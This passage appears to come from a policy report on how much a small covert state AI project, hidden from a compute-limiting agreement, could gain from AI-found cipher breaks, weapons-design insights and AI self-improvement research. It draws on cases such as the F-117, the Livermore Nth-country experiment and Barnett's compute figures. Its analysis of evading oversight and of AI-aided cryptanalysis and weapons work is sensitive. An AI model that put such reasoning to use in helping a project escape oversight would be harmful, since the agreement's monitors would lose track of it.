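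| 2^70 | 470 years | 4½ months |
| 2^80 | 480,000 years | 380 years |

A state with one server could exploit an attack that took 2^50 operations, but would get little use from an attack that took 2^64. A state with 10,000 chips could use the 2^64 attack to break a new key every two days. At first sight, then, a small project could make a wide range of discoveries that it couldn't use.

However, a state could run the attack on ordinary processors instead of the chips that run its model. Large states already have many of these processors, including whole computing centres at their intelligence agencies. A state could also build chips for one particular attack, as bitcoin miners have done for the calculation they need. In 2025 the miners together performed about 10^21 of those calculations a second, enough for 2^80 in 20 minutes, though they used as much electricity as a medium-sized country.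 An agreement that limited only AI chips would leave a state free to build such chips, the modern equivalent of bombes.

A small state without an intelligence agency would benefit less. It might know how to break a key but have no access to the cables that carry the messages.

The value of an attack also depends on how much one key unlocks. Modern websites and messaging programs usually agree on a new key for each conversation, so breaking one key exposes only one conversation. At two days a key, 10,000 chips could open about 180 conversations a year. That could be well worth the effort for conversations between ministers, but it would be useless for watching a whole army.

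Signing keys often stay in use for years. A state that recovered a software company's signing key could send false updates that every customer's computer would accept. It would need to break only one key and would not have to intercept old messages. Unlike reading recorded messages, though, this attack could leave a trace, because the state would have to get the update onto the victim's machine, where an investigator might later find a valid signature that the company never made.

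The most useful break for a small project would therefore be one that recovers keys with little computation from data the state already has. Anthropic mentions one such flaw in SIKE, a candidate in NIST's earlier competition that researchers broke completely in an hour on a laptop. Few people depended on SIKE, though it had reached a late stage of the competition before anyone noticed the flaw. Such breaks are probably much rarer in systems that important rivals use, since those systems get more scrutiny.

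### How long a break lasts if others are looking

Before AI, a secret of this kind could last a long time. By 1974, IBM's designers knew about differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way to attack ciphers, and they kept it secret at the NSA's request. The academics Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered and published it around 1990. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) asks whether the NSA also knew about the new weaknesses before the companies found them, a question that only people with access to classified information can answer.

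With AI, the wait may be much shorter. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) say that their researchers separately found weaknesses in internet cryptography within recent months, while testing unreleased models. They don't say whether the weaknesses were the same. Even so, the two companies' models probably became good enough at about the same time, since it would be a strange coincidence if both had succeeded now for unrelated reasons. If so, a third model of similar ability would probably succeed too.

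Some experts put the best Chinese models only about 90 days behind the leading American ones, according to *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026). Models that anyone can download also have some ability at cryptanalysis. *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the results of a test in which five models, one of them downloadable, broke between 65% and 86% of schemes with known practical breaks. Those breaks may have been described in the models' training data, which weakens this evidence, but the models also found a few apparently new flaws.

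The lottery from the discussion of mass deployment gives a rough idea of the timing. If a flaw takes an average of *T* hours of one copy's work to find, and rivals keep *m* equally good copies searching, then

expected time until a rival finds it = *T* ÷ *m*

The AES attack took about 7,000 copy-hours. For a flaw of similar difficulty, a rival with one copy on the problem would need nine or ten months on average. Twenty copies would need two weeks, and 500 would need 14 hours. If the rivals' models are three months behind and can't find the flaw until they catch up, the hidden project's lead grows by those three months.

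A few copies of a model are enough to find such a flaw. This helps a small project but also makes its advantage fragile, because a university or a state with one server can search for weaknesses too. The flaw stays secret only if others are not searching, have worse models, or keep quiet about what they find.

Governments may unintentionally give a hidden project longer to exploit a flaw in a cipher. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused their cryptography research at the NSA's request, and that the agency was considering security clearances for such work and a first look at the results. VandeHei reports that one motive was officials' fear that China might steal the findings. A pause reduces that risk, but if a hidden project already has a capable model, it also stops the people most likely to find the same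 flaw and get it fixed. Anthropic and OpenAI side with the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

A break in a cipher stays useful for some time after others discover it. Britain has until the end of 2030 to move its highest-priority systems to post-quantum encryption, and the American government has until 2035 to finish. According to Whitehouse, about 70% of British internet traffic already has this protection, so an attack on older methods would miss most of it. But the organisations that change last may include some whose messages a spy would most like to read.

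A new cipher also doesn't protect messages a rival has already recorded. The NSA warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read later. SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) points out that the NSA has secrets it wants to keep for at least 75 years. A state that has recorded such messages could keep breaking their keys one at a time for decades after everyone had stopped using the old cipher.

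## Weapons design, from stealth aircraft to the atomic bomb

A state that thinks of a better weapon still has to build it, whereas a state that finds a flaw in a cipher may need only a program, some processors and the intercepted messages to exploit it. The histories of the stealth aircraft and the atomic bomb are well enough documented to show how much work remains after someone has the idea.

### A Soviet theory and an American aircraft

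A radar sends out radio waves and picks up the echo. An aircraft's radar cross-section, σ, measures how strong an echo it returns. The waves spread out on the way to the aircraft and again on the way back, so the range *R* at which a given radar can detect it depends only weakly on σ:

*R* ∝ σ^(1/4)

Halving an aircraft's radar cross-section shortens the range at which radar can detect it by only 16%. To cut the range to a tenth, a designer has to make the cross-section 10,000 times smaller, so modest improvements achieve very little. In July 1956 Soviet radars tracked the first American U-2 spy planes to fly over the country. Under Project Rainbow, the CIA then tried various ways of making the U-2 harder to detect, but the Soviet Union went on tracking it.

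To make a reduction of that size, designers need to predict an aircraft's echo from its shape before anyone builds it. The usual approximation treated each small piece of the surface as part of an endless flat sheet. This works in the middle of a panel but goes wrong near the edge. Once a designer has angled the panels to reflect the main beam away from the radar, much of the remaining echo comes from the edges. In 1962 Pyotr Ufimtsev, a physicist in Moscow, published a way to include them:

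total echo = echo from the surfaces + correction for the edges

Ufimtsev derived the correction from the exact solution for a simple wedge and applied it to the edges of more complicated bodies.

The Soviet authorities saw no military use for the theory and allowed its publication. The US Air Force translated it in 1971. Four years later Denys Overholser, an engineer at Lockheed's advanced-projects division, the Skunk Works, realised that the theory could help a computer program predict the radar cross-section of a whole aircraft. Lockheed's team wrote the program in about five weeks. The computers of the time could not handle curved surfaces, so the program worked only with flat panels, and the resulting aircraft was faceted like a cut gemstone.

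Ufimtsev developed the theory in the Soviet Union, which had several experienced aircraft design bureaus and a 13-year head start but built nothing comparable. He later recalled that senior Soviet designers had shown no interest.

### Eight years from the program to a squadron

| Year | Step |
|---|---|
| 1962 | Ufimtsev publishes the theory in Moscow |
| 1971 | The US Air Force translates it |
| 1975 | Lockheed writes its program |
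| 1977 | The first of two demonstrators, called Have Blue, flies |
| 1981 | The F-117, the first operational stealth aircraft, makes its first flight |
| 1983 | The F-117 enters service |
| 1990 | Lockheed delivers the last of 59 production aircraft |

After writing the program, Lockheed had to check the program's predictions by putting models on a pole and measuring their radar echoes. Both demonstrators crashed during testing. For the F-117, the company saved time by using engines, flight controls and other parts from aircraft already in production. The first production aircraft crashed on its first flight in 1982 because somebody had connected the controls wrongly. The whole F-117 programme cost about $6.6 billion, or $111 million per production aircraft.

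If a modern model needed ten million tokens to write and test Lockheed's program, one running copy could do it in three days. The original work took five weeks, about 1% of the time between the program and the first squadron, so saving all five weeks would have made almost no difference to the schedule.

An idea can be a tiny part of a weapon's cost and still be necessary. Project Rainbow had money, aircraft and engineers, but it failed at a time when nobody could predict the radar echo of a complete aircraft well. The importance of an idea to a covert project depends on whether the project's owner already has everything else it needs.

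A model might have saved more time by finding the theory earlier. The theory had been in print for 13 years, and in English for four, when Lockheed used it. In the cautious SemiAnalysis test used earlier, an eight-chip server reads about 7,000 tokens a second while it writes. If a technical paper has 15,000 tokens, a model on that server could read 10,000 papers and comment on each in about six hours. A very small project could therefore easily search a rival's published research for neglected ideas.

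But most of the papers the model found would be useless. If it recommended one paper in a hundred, the state would have a hundred candidates. It would need engineers who could recognise the good one and a way to test it. Lockheed had both, and a customer who badly wanted the result.

Some military ideas also need very little manufacturing. During the Second World War, British scientists realised that bombers could confuse German radar by dropping strips of metal foil. Britain held the idea back for more than a year, partly for fear that Germany would copy it. Germany had also thought of it and kept it secret for the same reason. On the first night Britain used the foil, in July 1943, it lost 12 of 791 bombers, far fewer than usual. The modern equivalent might be new software for radars, jammers or drones that a state already owns. A small project would do better to look for ideas like these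 than to design a new aircraft, though the advantage may not last. German defences adapted to the foil within months.

### Three physicists at Livermore

In the early 1960s, American officials worried about the "Nth country" problem, the question of which states would be next to get nuclear weapons. The Livermore laboratory in California, which designs American warheads, tested whether a government with limited resources could design a bomb from public information (documents released by the National Security Archive, 2025).

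In the spring of 1964 the laboratory gave the task to David Dobson and David Pipkorn, two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They could use the laboratory's computers but no secret information. They had to communicate in writing with the committee overseeing them, so that nobody could give anything away through a facial expression.

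The laboratory expected the work to take a year, but it took nearly three and required about three person-years of effort. In April 1967 the design underwent a "hypothetical test", in which nobody built or exploded anything. Dobson and Selden did not learn the result until after their final briefing, when James Frank, a veteran weapons designer, told them that their bomb "would have made a pretty impressive bang", roughly on the scale of Hiroshima.

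Frank did not think that just any three physicists could have done it, since these three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. Unlike the wartime scientists at Los Alamos who designed the first bombs, they also knew from the start that a bomb was possible and had two decades of published research to draw on. The result applies only to a basic weapon. Dobson and Selden saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without explosive tests.

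If the experiment's three newcomers could design a workable bomb from public sources in the 1960s, a very capable model might do the same with only a few running copies. But the model would save a state little money, because physicists are a small expense next to a production facility. An appendix to the report put the cost of a typical facility at $60 million, plus $10 million a year to run it with several hundred staff. If each physicist cost the laboratory $20,000 a year, which is a guess, the whole design cost $60,000, a thousandth of the price of the facility.

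According to the appendix, producing plutonium is the main expense. The National Security Archive likewise describes access to fissile material, which sustains the chain reaction, as the most significant barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons.

Frank also thought that official blueprints for the bomb might convey some basic facts, but that most technical people would expect understanding to be much harder to transfer. Many people after the war believed instead that a few pieces of paper could pass the secret to another country. Much of the understanding is tacit knowledge, skill that people gain through practice and by working with experienced colleagues. A model could do some of what those colleagues do, such as answering questions and criticising plans, but it would have trouble teaching a technician manual skills or noticing a mistake that nobody had described to it.

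### Where the Manhattan Project's money went

The table breaks down the cost of a complete programme, the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The figures come from Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, run to the end of 1945, and are in the dollars of the time.

| Part of the project | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, mainly uranium enrichment | $1,188 million | 63% |
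| Hanford, plutonium production | $390 million | 21% |
| Special operating materials and heavy water plants | $130 million | 7% |
| Los Alamos, the design laboratory | $74 million | 4% |
| Other research and development | $70 million | 4% |
| Government overhead | $37 million | 2% |

The Manhattan Project's two large production sites took 84% of its money, and Los Alamos took 4%. Even that 4% paid for much more than thinking, because Los Alamos also ran experiments, made parts and assembled the bombs. The project employed around 125,000 people at its peak, of whom at most a couple of thousand worked on operations at Los Alamos.

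A 4% share limits how much money a perfect designer could save, but time may matter more to a state. Design and production can go on side by side, so

time to first weapon = the longer of *D* and *M*, plus *A*

where *D* is the time needed for the design, *M* the time needed to produce the material and *A* the time needed for assembly. If a design takes three years and the material takes six, a model that finishes the design in a week saves nothing at all. If the state already has the material, *M* is zero and the same model saves nearly three years.

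The Manhattan Project's two bombs differed in how much they depended on the pace of design work. Los Alamos finished designing its uranium bomb months before Oak Ridge had produced enough uranium for it. For the plutonium bomb, design and plutonium production finished closer together, because the laboratory had to abandon its first design in 1944 and start on another. Extra help with design might have made the plutonium bomb ready slightly sooner, but not the uranium bomb.

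An idea could also shorten *M* if it made production cheaper or easier to hide. Such an idea would be worth more than a better bomb design, but the state would still have to develop the process and build a plant. That can take years even with stolen plans. The Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan left the Netherlands with designs for enrichment equipment in 1975, and Pakistan then needed most of a decade and a network of foreign suppliers to produce material for weapons.

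### Language models at the weapons laboratories

American weapons laboratories already have the materials, factories and experts that most states lack, so they are a good place to look for what a language model can add. In August 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that it was running OpenAI's o3 on Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network. Venado has 2,560 of Nvidia's Grace Hopper chips. At the cautious rate used throughout this report, 20 copies per eight chips, it could run about 6,400 copies if the laboratories didn't also need it for other work.

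Three months later the White House launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to connect the government's supercomputers, data and AI models. Scientific American's *Trump’s Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons* reports that seven of its first 26 challenges concern nuclear weapons and national security. One is to search an archive of old data, including classified test results and unclassified research, some of it still handwritten or on film. Herbert Lin of Stanford University has no doubt that the archive contains interesting things nobody has found. Another challenge is to speed up the handover from weapons designers to manufacturers.

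The most concrete result so far is Aires Tide, a cone-shaped test vehicle that carries no warhead and measures the heat and vibration a nuclear weapon would experience on its way to a target. In its June announcement, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the laboratories, called it 15 times cheaper and seven times faster to develop than with traditional manufacturing (NNSA 2026). Sandia National Laboratories' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests* reports that the work took five months instead of about two years, which is only roughly five times faster.

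SIGNAL Media's *Turning the Tide in AI Mechanical Engineering* describes how the engineers connected an AI model to the simulation programs they already used. An engineer could ask for a structure that held the payload in a certain place without letting it overheat, and the model would run simulations, compare the results and offer several options. Daniel Turner, who led the project at Sandia, said engineers had previously spent 99% of their time setting up such runs.

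The model therefore mostly operated other tools. El Capitan, one of the world's fastest supercomputers, modelled heat and vibration. The teams then tested the design in wind tunnels and dropped two small versions from a balloon at 32,000 feet. They also needed an unusual printer, because outside companies could not print the body at the required size and speed.

No published figure separates AI's contribution from that of 3D printing. Sandia National Laboratories says that printing the seven pieces of the body together saved a lot of time and money by itself. Aires Tide was also a demonstrator that nobody intends to mass-produce, so it skipped much of the work a real weapon requires.

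Williams (2026), the head of the NNSA, writes in *This Is Not Your Father’s Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle* that the Genesis Mission will use classified data to improve warhead designs. Williams also tries to reassure readers that not just anyone can get a useful nuclear weapon design from an AI model, citing the safeguards on commercial models and the secrecy of the laboratories' computers. Safeguards might not stop a state that controls its own model, but that state would still lack the American data, codes and test ranges.

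### Simulated ignition

Fusion research shows more clearly how the work divides between a language model and the tools around it, because the laboratories publish more of this research. In inertial confinement fusion, lasers or other drivers compress a small capsule of fuel until it ignites. Researchers study it as a possible source of energy, and the laboratories that maintain the American nuclear stockpile do much of the work.

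*Multi-Agent Design Assistant for the Simulation of Inertial Fusion Energy* (Shachar, Fernández-Godino and colleagues, 2025) describes a team of AI agents with access to one of Livermore's physics codes. One agent planned the work, others prepared and ran simulations, and another suggested improvements. The system also trained an emulator, a program that approximates the physics code's results almost instantly. The agents used it to test 20 capsule designs, studied the resulting plots and chose the next 20. By the ninth round, every design ignited in simulation.

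The language model's workload was small. Even if each of the nine rounds took 100,000 tokens, which is probably more than it needed, one copy could have written them all in about six hours. Training a typical emulator, though, takes about 3,000 simulations of around five minutes each. Running them one after another would take more than ten days, so a laboratory would use a supercomputer to run many at once. A later version of the system by Fernandez-Godino, Nissen and colleagues (2026) has an agent dedicated to launching sets of simulations on supercomputers.

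All this depends on the physics code, which scientists have improved over many years by comparing its predictions with measurements. Shachar and colleagues point out that their designs exist only in simulation. Before anyone could use the system to plan real experiments, they would need to calibrate it against experimental data and test where the simulation differs from reality.

A state without a good physics code could ask a model to write one. Models write excellent software, and some of the agent software is public. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Meet URSA* (2026) describes an open-source package of agents that plan experiments, run simulations and analyse the results. The hard part would be checking the new code's accuracy. Unlike a mathematical proof, which a computer can check without any data about the world, a physics code can run without errors and still give wrong answers.

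### What the models get wrong

In April 2026, Los Alamos physicist Radha Bahukutumbi thought the next big fusion breakthrough could come from AI, according to *When AI meets fusion* (Gibson, 2026). Six months later, Bahukutumbi was the lead author of *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (Radha, Meyerhofer and colleagues, 2026), which reported more sobering results from a test of 22 models.

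The team wrote 250 questions about fusion, from basic physics to specialised problems. Each model answered every question three times without internet access. Three language models, two of which were also taking the test, graded the answers without knowing which model had written them. Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest, with 69 out of 100. Every model scored lowest on calculations, where the best score was 59. Depending on the model, between 58% and 71% of the numerical answers contained a critical error, such as a wrong equation or unit.

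The test left out the newest models, which would probably do better. A model that can run code and check its units would also avoid some of these errors. But other results suggest a problem that better arithmetic would not solve. Searching the scientific literature raised GPT-5.4's score only from 63.2 to at most 64.5, which is within the margin of error, while the smaller Gemma 4's score rose from 35 to 49. GPT-5.4 apparently already knew most of the useful published material.

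Much of what the model did not know may be unpublished. Fusion experiments are expensive and rare, and Radha and colleagues note that successes are more likely to appear in scientific papers, while records of failed experiments may be missing or badly documented. Designers can learn from those failures where the theory is wrong. A laboratory with its own records can give them to a model, but a newcomer would have to repeat many of the experiments.

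Even the American laboratories, with their archives and supercomputers, still collect new data. In August 2026, Sandia reported a rocket flight that measured the vibrations of re-entry into the atmosphere. The data will help engineers design non-nuclear components for the first new American nuclear weapon in nearly 30 years, according to *Sounding rocket test helps design components for new weapon system* (Vigil, 2026).

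Manufacturing is also a concern for the United States, which has known how to design pits, the plutonium cores of warheads, for eighty years. The government is spending heavily on making them, and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is trying to greatly accelerate production. *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits* (Spaulding and Asplund, 2026) criticises this effort as unsafe and unnecessary.

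### Which states lack only the idea

The value of a weapons insight from a few copies depends mostly on what the state already has. A state gains almost nothing from a bomb design if it has no fissile material and no way to produce it, or from a stealth aircraft design if it cannot build jet engines. Such a state could try to buy what it lacks, but keeping the AI model secret would not hide the purchases or factories that foreign intelligence agencies look for.

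An established military power with its own simulation codes, test data and production lines can put an idea to use much sooner. A model running on one server might find a forgotten result in the state's archives, or run the simulation codes day and night. If the laboratory has only a few experts in some narrow field, twenty copies of the model could help them considerably. The simulations would need far more computing than the model, but the state may already have supercomputers for them, as the United States does. Whether it could keep using them freely would depend on how an agreement treated them.

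Such a state is also the least likely to be short of ideas, because it employs thousands of designers. Rivals with permitted fleets can also search their own archives with thousands of copies. The state's largest gains would probably come from shortening routine work, as Aires Tide did. Finishing a project in five months instead of two years is useful, but it falls far short of a decisive advantage, especially if rivals are speeding up too.

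A radical nuclear design would also be difficult to test. Most nuclear powers stopped explosive testing in the 1990s, and a test would be very hard to hide. Without one, a leader would have to trust a weapon that had worked only in simulation, on the advice of a secret model. A state can test conventional weapons more discreetly, but it still has to build enough of them to matter.

The states with most to gain are probably those in between, which have strong industries and perhaps a stock of suitable material but no experienced design team. For them *D* could be the longer of the two times, and a few copies could shorten it and reduce the number of people who knew about the project. But the Livermore experiment needed only three physicists, so even for these states the model would replace a small team that an industrial state could probably have recruited anyway.

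## Research ideas that improve AI itself

An idea that improves AI could give a hidden project more copies of its model, or better ones, whereas a weapons idea leaves it with the same few copies.

Some of these ideas would make inference more efficient. If the copies on one server found a way to halve the chip time each token takes, the server could run 40 copies instead of 20. Other ideas would reduce the computing needed to train a model to a given level of ability. These take longer to help, because the project has to train a new model or retrain its old one, but they could make every copy more capable.

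The amount of computing needed to train a model of a given ability is falling quickly. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collect estimates of the yearly saving that range from 1.5-fold for small training runs to tenfold for the whole process of making a model. For a small project to train on eight chips what 10,000 can train today, the computing required would have to fall by a factor of 1,250. At a threefold saving a year, the rate Cunningham and colleagues use in their own calculations, that would take the whole field six and a half years, and by then the project's rivals would have the same savings on far more chips.

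### Why ideas need experiments

Nobody can reliably predict whether a change to a model's design or training will help without testing it. Researchers train one model with the change and one without, then compare them. Because training involves randomness, they repeat the comparison to check that the difference isn't luck. They then try larger models, because a gain on a small model may disappear on a larger one.

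Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments, and 10% to the final training of models. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, found a similar pattern when it had AI agents try to speed up the training of a small language model. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, although METR thinks a better set-up would have needed fewer experiments.

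Copies doing AI research compete with their own experiments for chips, whereas a copy working on a mathematical problem needs only the chips it runs on.

### Ten times the labour on the same chips

How much this matters depends on whether good thinking can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe AI research with a production function, a formula for how much a given set of inputs produces. If *K* is the computing available for experiments and *L* is research labour, human or AI, then

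research effort = (γ × *K*^((σ − 1) ÷ σ) + (1 − γ) × *L*^((σ − 1) ÷ σ))^(σ ÷ (σ − 1))

Here γ is the weight on computing, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, now between computing and research labour. A value below 1 again means that the scarce input sets a limit. If σ is above 1, researchers can make up for missing experiments, for instance by choosing the remaining ones more carefully.

Suppose that *K* and *L* both start at 1 and have equal weight, so that research effort is also 1. Labour then rises tenfold while computing stays the same. If the two are good substitutes, with σ at 2.58, effort becomes

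(½ × 1 + ½ × 10^0.61)^1.63 = 4.6

If they are strict complements, σ is 0 and the formula reduces to the smaller of *K* and *L*. Effort stays at 1 because the extra researchers have nothing to test their ideas on. With a thousand times the labour, effort would reach about 330 in the first case and still be 1 in the second.

A hidden project is also short of research labour, because most of its labour comes from AI copies, which need chips too. In this formula, dividing both inputs by 1,250 divides research effort by 1,250, whatever the value of σ. Being able to substitute labour for chips therefore helps a small project only if it can get labour from somewhere else, such as human researchers. A state with eight chips for experiments, but as much research labour as a rival with 10,000, would manage about a third of the rival's effort if σ were 2.58, and a 1,250th if the two inputs were strict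 complements.

Small teams have the advantage of duplicating less work. Whitfill and Wu account for this by raising research effort to a power λ, which is at most 1. A λ of 0.7 roughly matches the rule of thumb that ten times the computing makes progress five times as fast. With that value, a project with 1/1,250 of the effort would progress about 150 times more slowly, rather than 1,250 times.

### Two estimates from the same companies

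Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ using data on OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They looked at how computing per employee changed as wages rose relative to the price of computing. The first version of their model gave a σ of 2.58, which makes computing and labor good substitutes. The second gave −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would make the two strict complements.

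The two versions give different results because they measure experiments differently. The first uses raw computing power, while the second uses the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its best model, and the best models grew enormously over the decade.

Suppose wages double, a calculation becomes ten times cheaper, and a leading model comes to need a hundred times as many calculations. Relative to wages, computing is twenty times cheaper, but an experiment on a full-size model is five times more expensive. Over the same period, the companies shift their spending from staff to computing. If raw computing matters most, they switched to the input that had become cheaper, which suggests it can replace staff. If full-size experiments matter most, they spent more on something that had become more expensive, which suggests they couldn't do without it.

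Both estimates rest on only 27 observations. Whitfill and Wu assumed that research used a third as much computing as training for every company and year, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for the same year in which experiments used nine times as much computing as final training runs. A constant error in the ratio would not affect the results, but if the ratio changed over time, both could be wrong. The assumption also fixes the number of full-size experiments in advance, which is a particular problem for the second version.

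The first result also depends on how the price of computing is calculated. When Whitfill and Wu calculated it another way, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold of 1 under which labour and computing are complements. Ten times as much labour would then raise research effort to 2.9 times its starting level. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, now describe the findings as inconclusive.

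A small project depends heavily on how much it can learn about large models from experiments that use little compute. Whitfill and Wu point out that if researchers can learn what they need from experiments a thousandth of the full size, they can run a thousand times as many.

### Choosing experiments well

A good researcher also gets more out of each experiment. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models do this on eight AI research tasks, including selecting training data and training small language models. The study recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard for the models.

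Each expert or model decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a separate AI model wrote all the code. This let Jaffe and Sherburn measure judgement separately from programming skill. Each participant had up to 40 hours of computing on one H100.

The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, used experimental computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempt (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). A run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. OpenAI's older o1 scored 0.07 on the same efficiency scale. Among leading models, the efficiency score has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

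The result applies more directly to a small project than to a big company, because one H100 is the kind of equipment a small project would have. A project with eight chips for experiments could give one to each of eight copies and expect the copies to use them better than good human researchers would.

However, the 2.3 is a speedup on the same chip. Opus 5.5 could reach in about 17 hours a result that took the best expert 40, but this doesn't show that it could do so with fewer chips, or that it could replace an experiment too large for the chips it had. A rival with the same model would get the same speedup on all of its own chips. If the rival's model were six months newer, and the recent trend held, it would gain another factor of four.

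The tasks also left out some of the hardest parts of research, because Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems and gave the models a quick, reliable score for each attempt. When they withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the two models they tested became about half as efficient, though with so few tasks this could be chance.

None of the models produced a really new idea. Jaffe and Sherburn had another model classify 540 of the final submissions and about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs, and it found no component that was missing from the published literature. Most of the better submissions combined known methods. The human experts didn't invent anything new either, so the test may have been too short for that. Still, it gives no evidence that a few copies would find an idea that lets eight chips match the output of thousands.

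A project with more copies than experiments to run could use the spare copies to think. Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 keep working between experiments until it had written 200,000 tokens, which takes one copy 83 minutes, or the current experiment had finished. The model's efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38, but the uncertainty interval of 0.86 to 2.18 includes 1, which would mean no gain.

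A covert project could skip an experiment if its model could predict the result. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. The best models' accuracy was about halfway between that of naively guessing the previous score and the limit set by randomness. On the current trend, models would close 90% of the gap between the two by late 2030. For now, a covert project could skip some experiments but would still have to run most of them.

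### Gains that need scale

Even a successful experiment on a few chips may give the wrong impression of an idea's value. Earlier research estimated that better algorithms made language model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without well-known improvements to find out where this gain came from, and measured how much computing each improvement saved.

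The tested improvements saved less than a factor of ten in total. Including others from published studies still left the gain on small models below a factor of 100. Because the savings overlapped, the combination saved only a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 expected from multiplying the separate results.

Gundlach and colleagues then compared an older design, the LSTM, with the Transformer, the 2017 design on which today's language models are based. The Transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computing. It needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computing to reach a low level of performance, and about a twenty-ninth to reach a higher one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated a reduction in computing of around 350-fold for 2023 training budgets.

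The researchers could account for a 3,360-fold total gain by 2023. The move to the Transformer and a better balance between model size and training data contributed a factor of about 1,300, and both help more at larger scale. Everything else contributed a factor of 2.6. The exact numbers are uncertain because the researchers' largest model had only 29 million parameters, and the results for larger models are extrapolated.

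Gundlach and colleagues conclude that companies with a lot of computing have gained far more from better algorithms than small developers have. With a training budget of 10^16 calculations, the whole decade's progress may have been worth only a factor of 20. But a hidden server with eight H100s would reach that budget in about three seconds, if each H100 achieves 40% of its nominal 10^15 calculations a second. In 47 days it could do 1.3 × 10^22, the budget they use for 2023. One server can therefore benefit from most of the ideas already found that help at large scale.

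Testing the next such idea is much harder. Training the leading models of 2025 took roughly 10^25 to 10^26 calculations, which would take one server 100 to 1,000 years, or a site with 10,000 chips one to ten months. A small project could try the idea on a small model, but Gundlach and colleagues warn that an important improvement may look modest at that scale, or even make the model worse. The project might therefore discard a good idea.

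Cunningham and colleagues suggest a reason to be less pessimistic. Researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because companies kept buying more chips, so there was little reason to look for methods that suit small training runs. A project that could never get more chips would look for those methods, as university researchers already do to some extent. This is plausible, but nobody knows how large the undiscovered savings at small scale are.

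### What researchers have found on small machines

Individual inventions offer more support for the small project than the totals do. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 innovations behind two openly published models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much computing the original experiments for each innovation used. About half would still have been possible with a limit of eight H100s, and about half with a limit on total calculations equal to what OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019.

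The last column below converts some of Barnett's figures into time on one server, again at 40% of the chips' nominal speed.

| Innovation | Purpose | Calculations in the original experiments | Time on eight H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW (2017) | adjusts a model's weights during training | 1.8 × 10^19 | 1½ hours |
| Transformer (2017) | basic design of language models | 4.0 × 10^19 | 3½ hours |
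| FlashAttention (2022) | makes better use of a chip's memory | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2 days |
| Grouped query attention (2023) | shrinks the stored record of a context | 1.9 × 10^21 | 1 week |
| Chinchilla scaling laws (2022) | balance model size against training data | 1.1 × 10^23 | 1 year |
| Multi-head latent attention (2024) | shrinks the stored context further | 1.6 × 10^23 | 18 months |

The Transformer is the most striking case. Its inventors used a single machine with eight chips, much weaker than H100s, and the design was already clearly better than its predecessors at that scale. So the idea behind most of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues measured came from an experiment that a hidden server could repeat in an afternoon. However, most of the benefit went to those who could later train large models with the design.

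Barnett's figures include only the experiments in the published papers. They leave out failed attempts, the earlier research that each paper built on, and later tests that showed the method still worked in large models. Where the experiments needed a significant amount of computing, that amount grew about 2.5-fold a year, and Barnett projects that a typical innovation will need around 1,000 H100s by 2028. But researchers with plenty of chips have little reason to use them sparingly, so some of these innovations could probably have come from smaller experiments.

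A more recent example is Muon, which does the same job as AdamW. It came out of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible on eight H100s. Developers have since used Muon to train much larger models, including the trillion-parameter Kimi K2, according to an earlier note by METR (2026).

By March 2026 the record in the contest was about 86 seconds. At that speed, one server could in principle do a thousand training runs a day, enough to test many ideas. Methods for adjusting weights, such as Muon, are also among the most likely to carry over to large models. Gundlach and colleagues compared two older methods of this kind and found that the better one's advantage stayed about the same at every model size they tested. But that advantage was less than twofold, so although such discoveries may be the easiest for a small project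 to make, they may also be too small to greatly improve its position.

AI agents have begun to set records in such contests. According to Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents spent two weeks on a version where the goal was to train the model in the fewest steps. The better agent needed 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human record of 2,990. Together the agents made about 10,000 training runs and used 14,000 hours of H200 time. Running two agents takes only a fraction of one server, but on eight H200s their experiments would have taken two and a half months.

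### Cheaper inference

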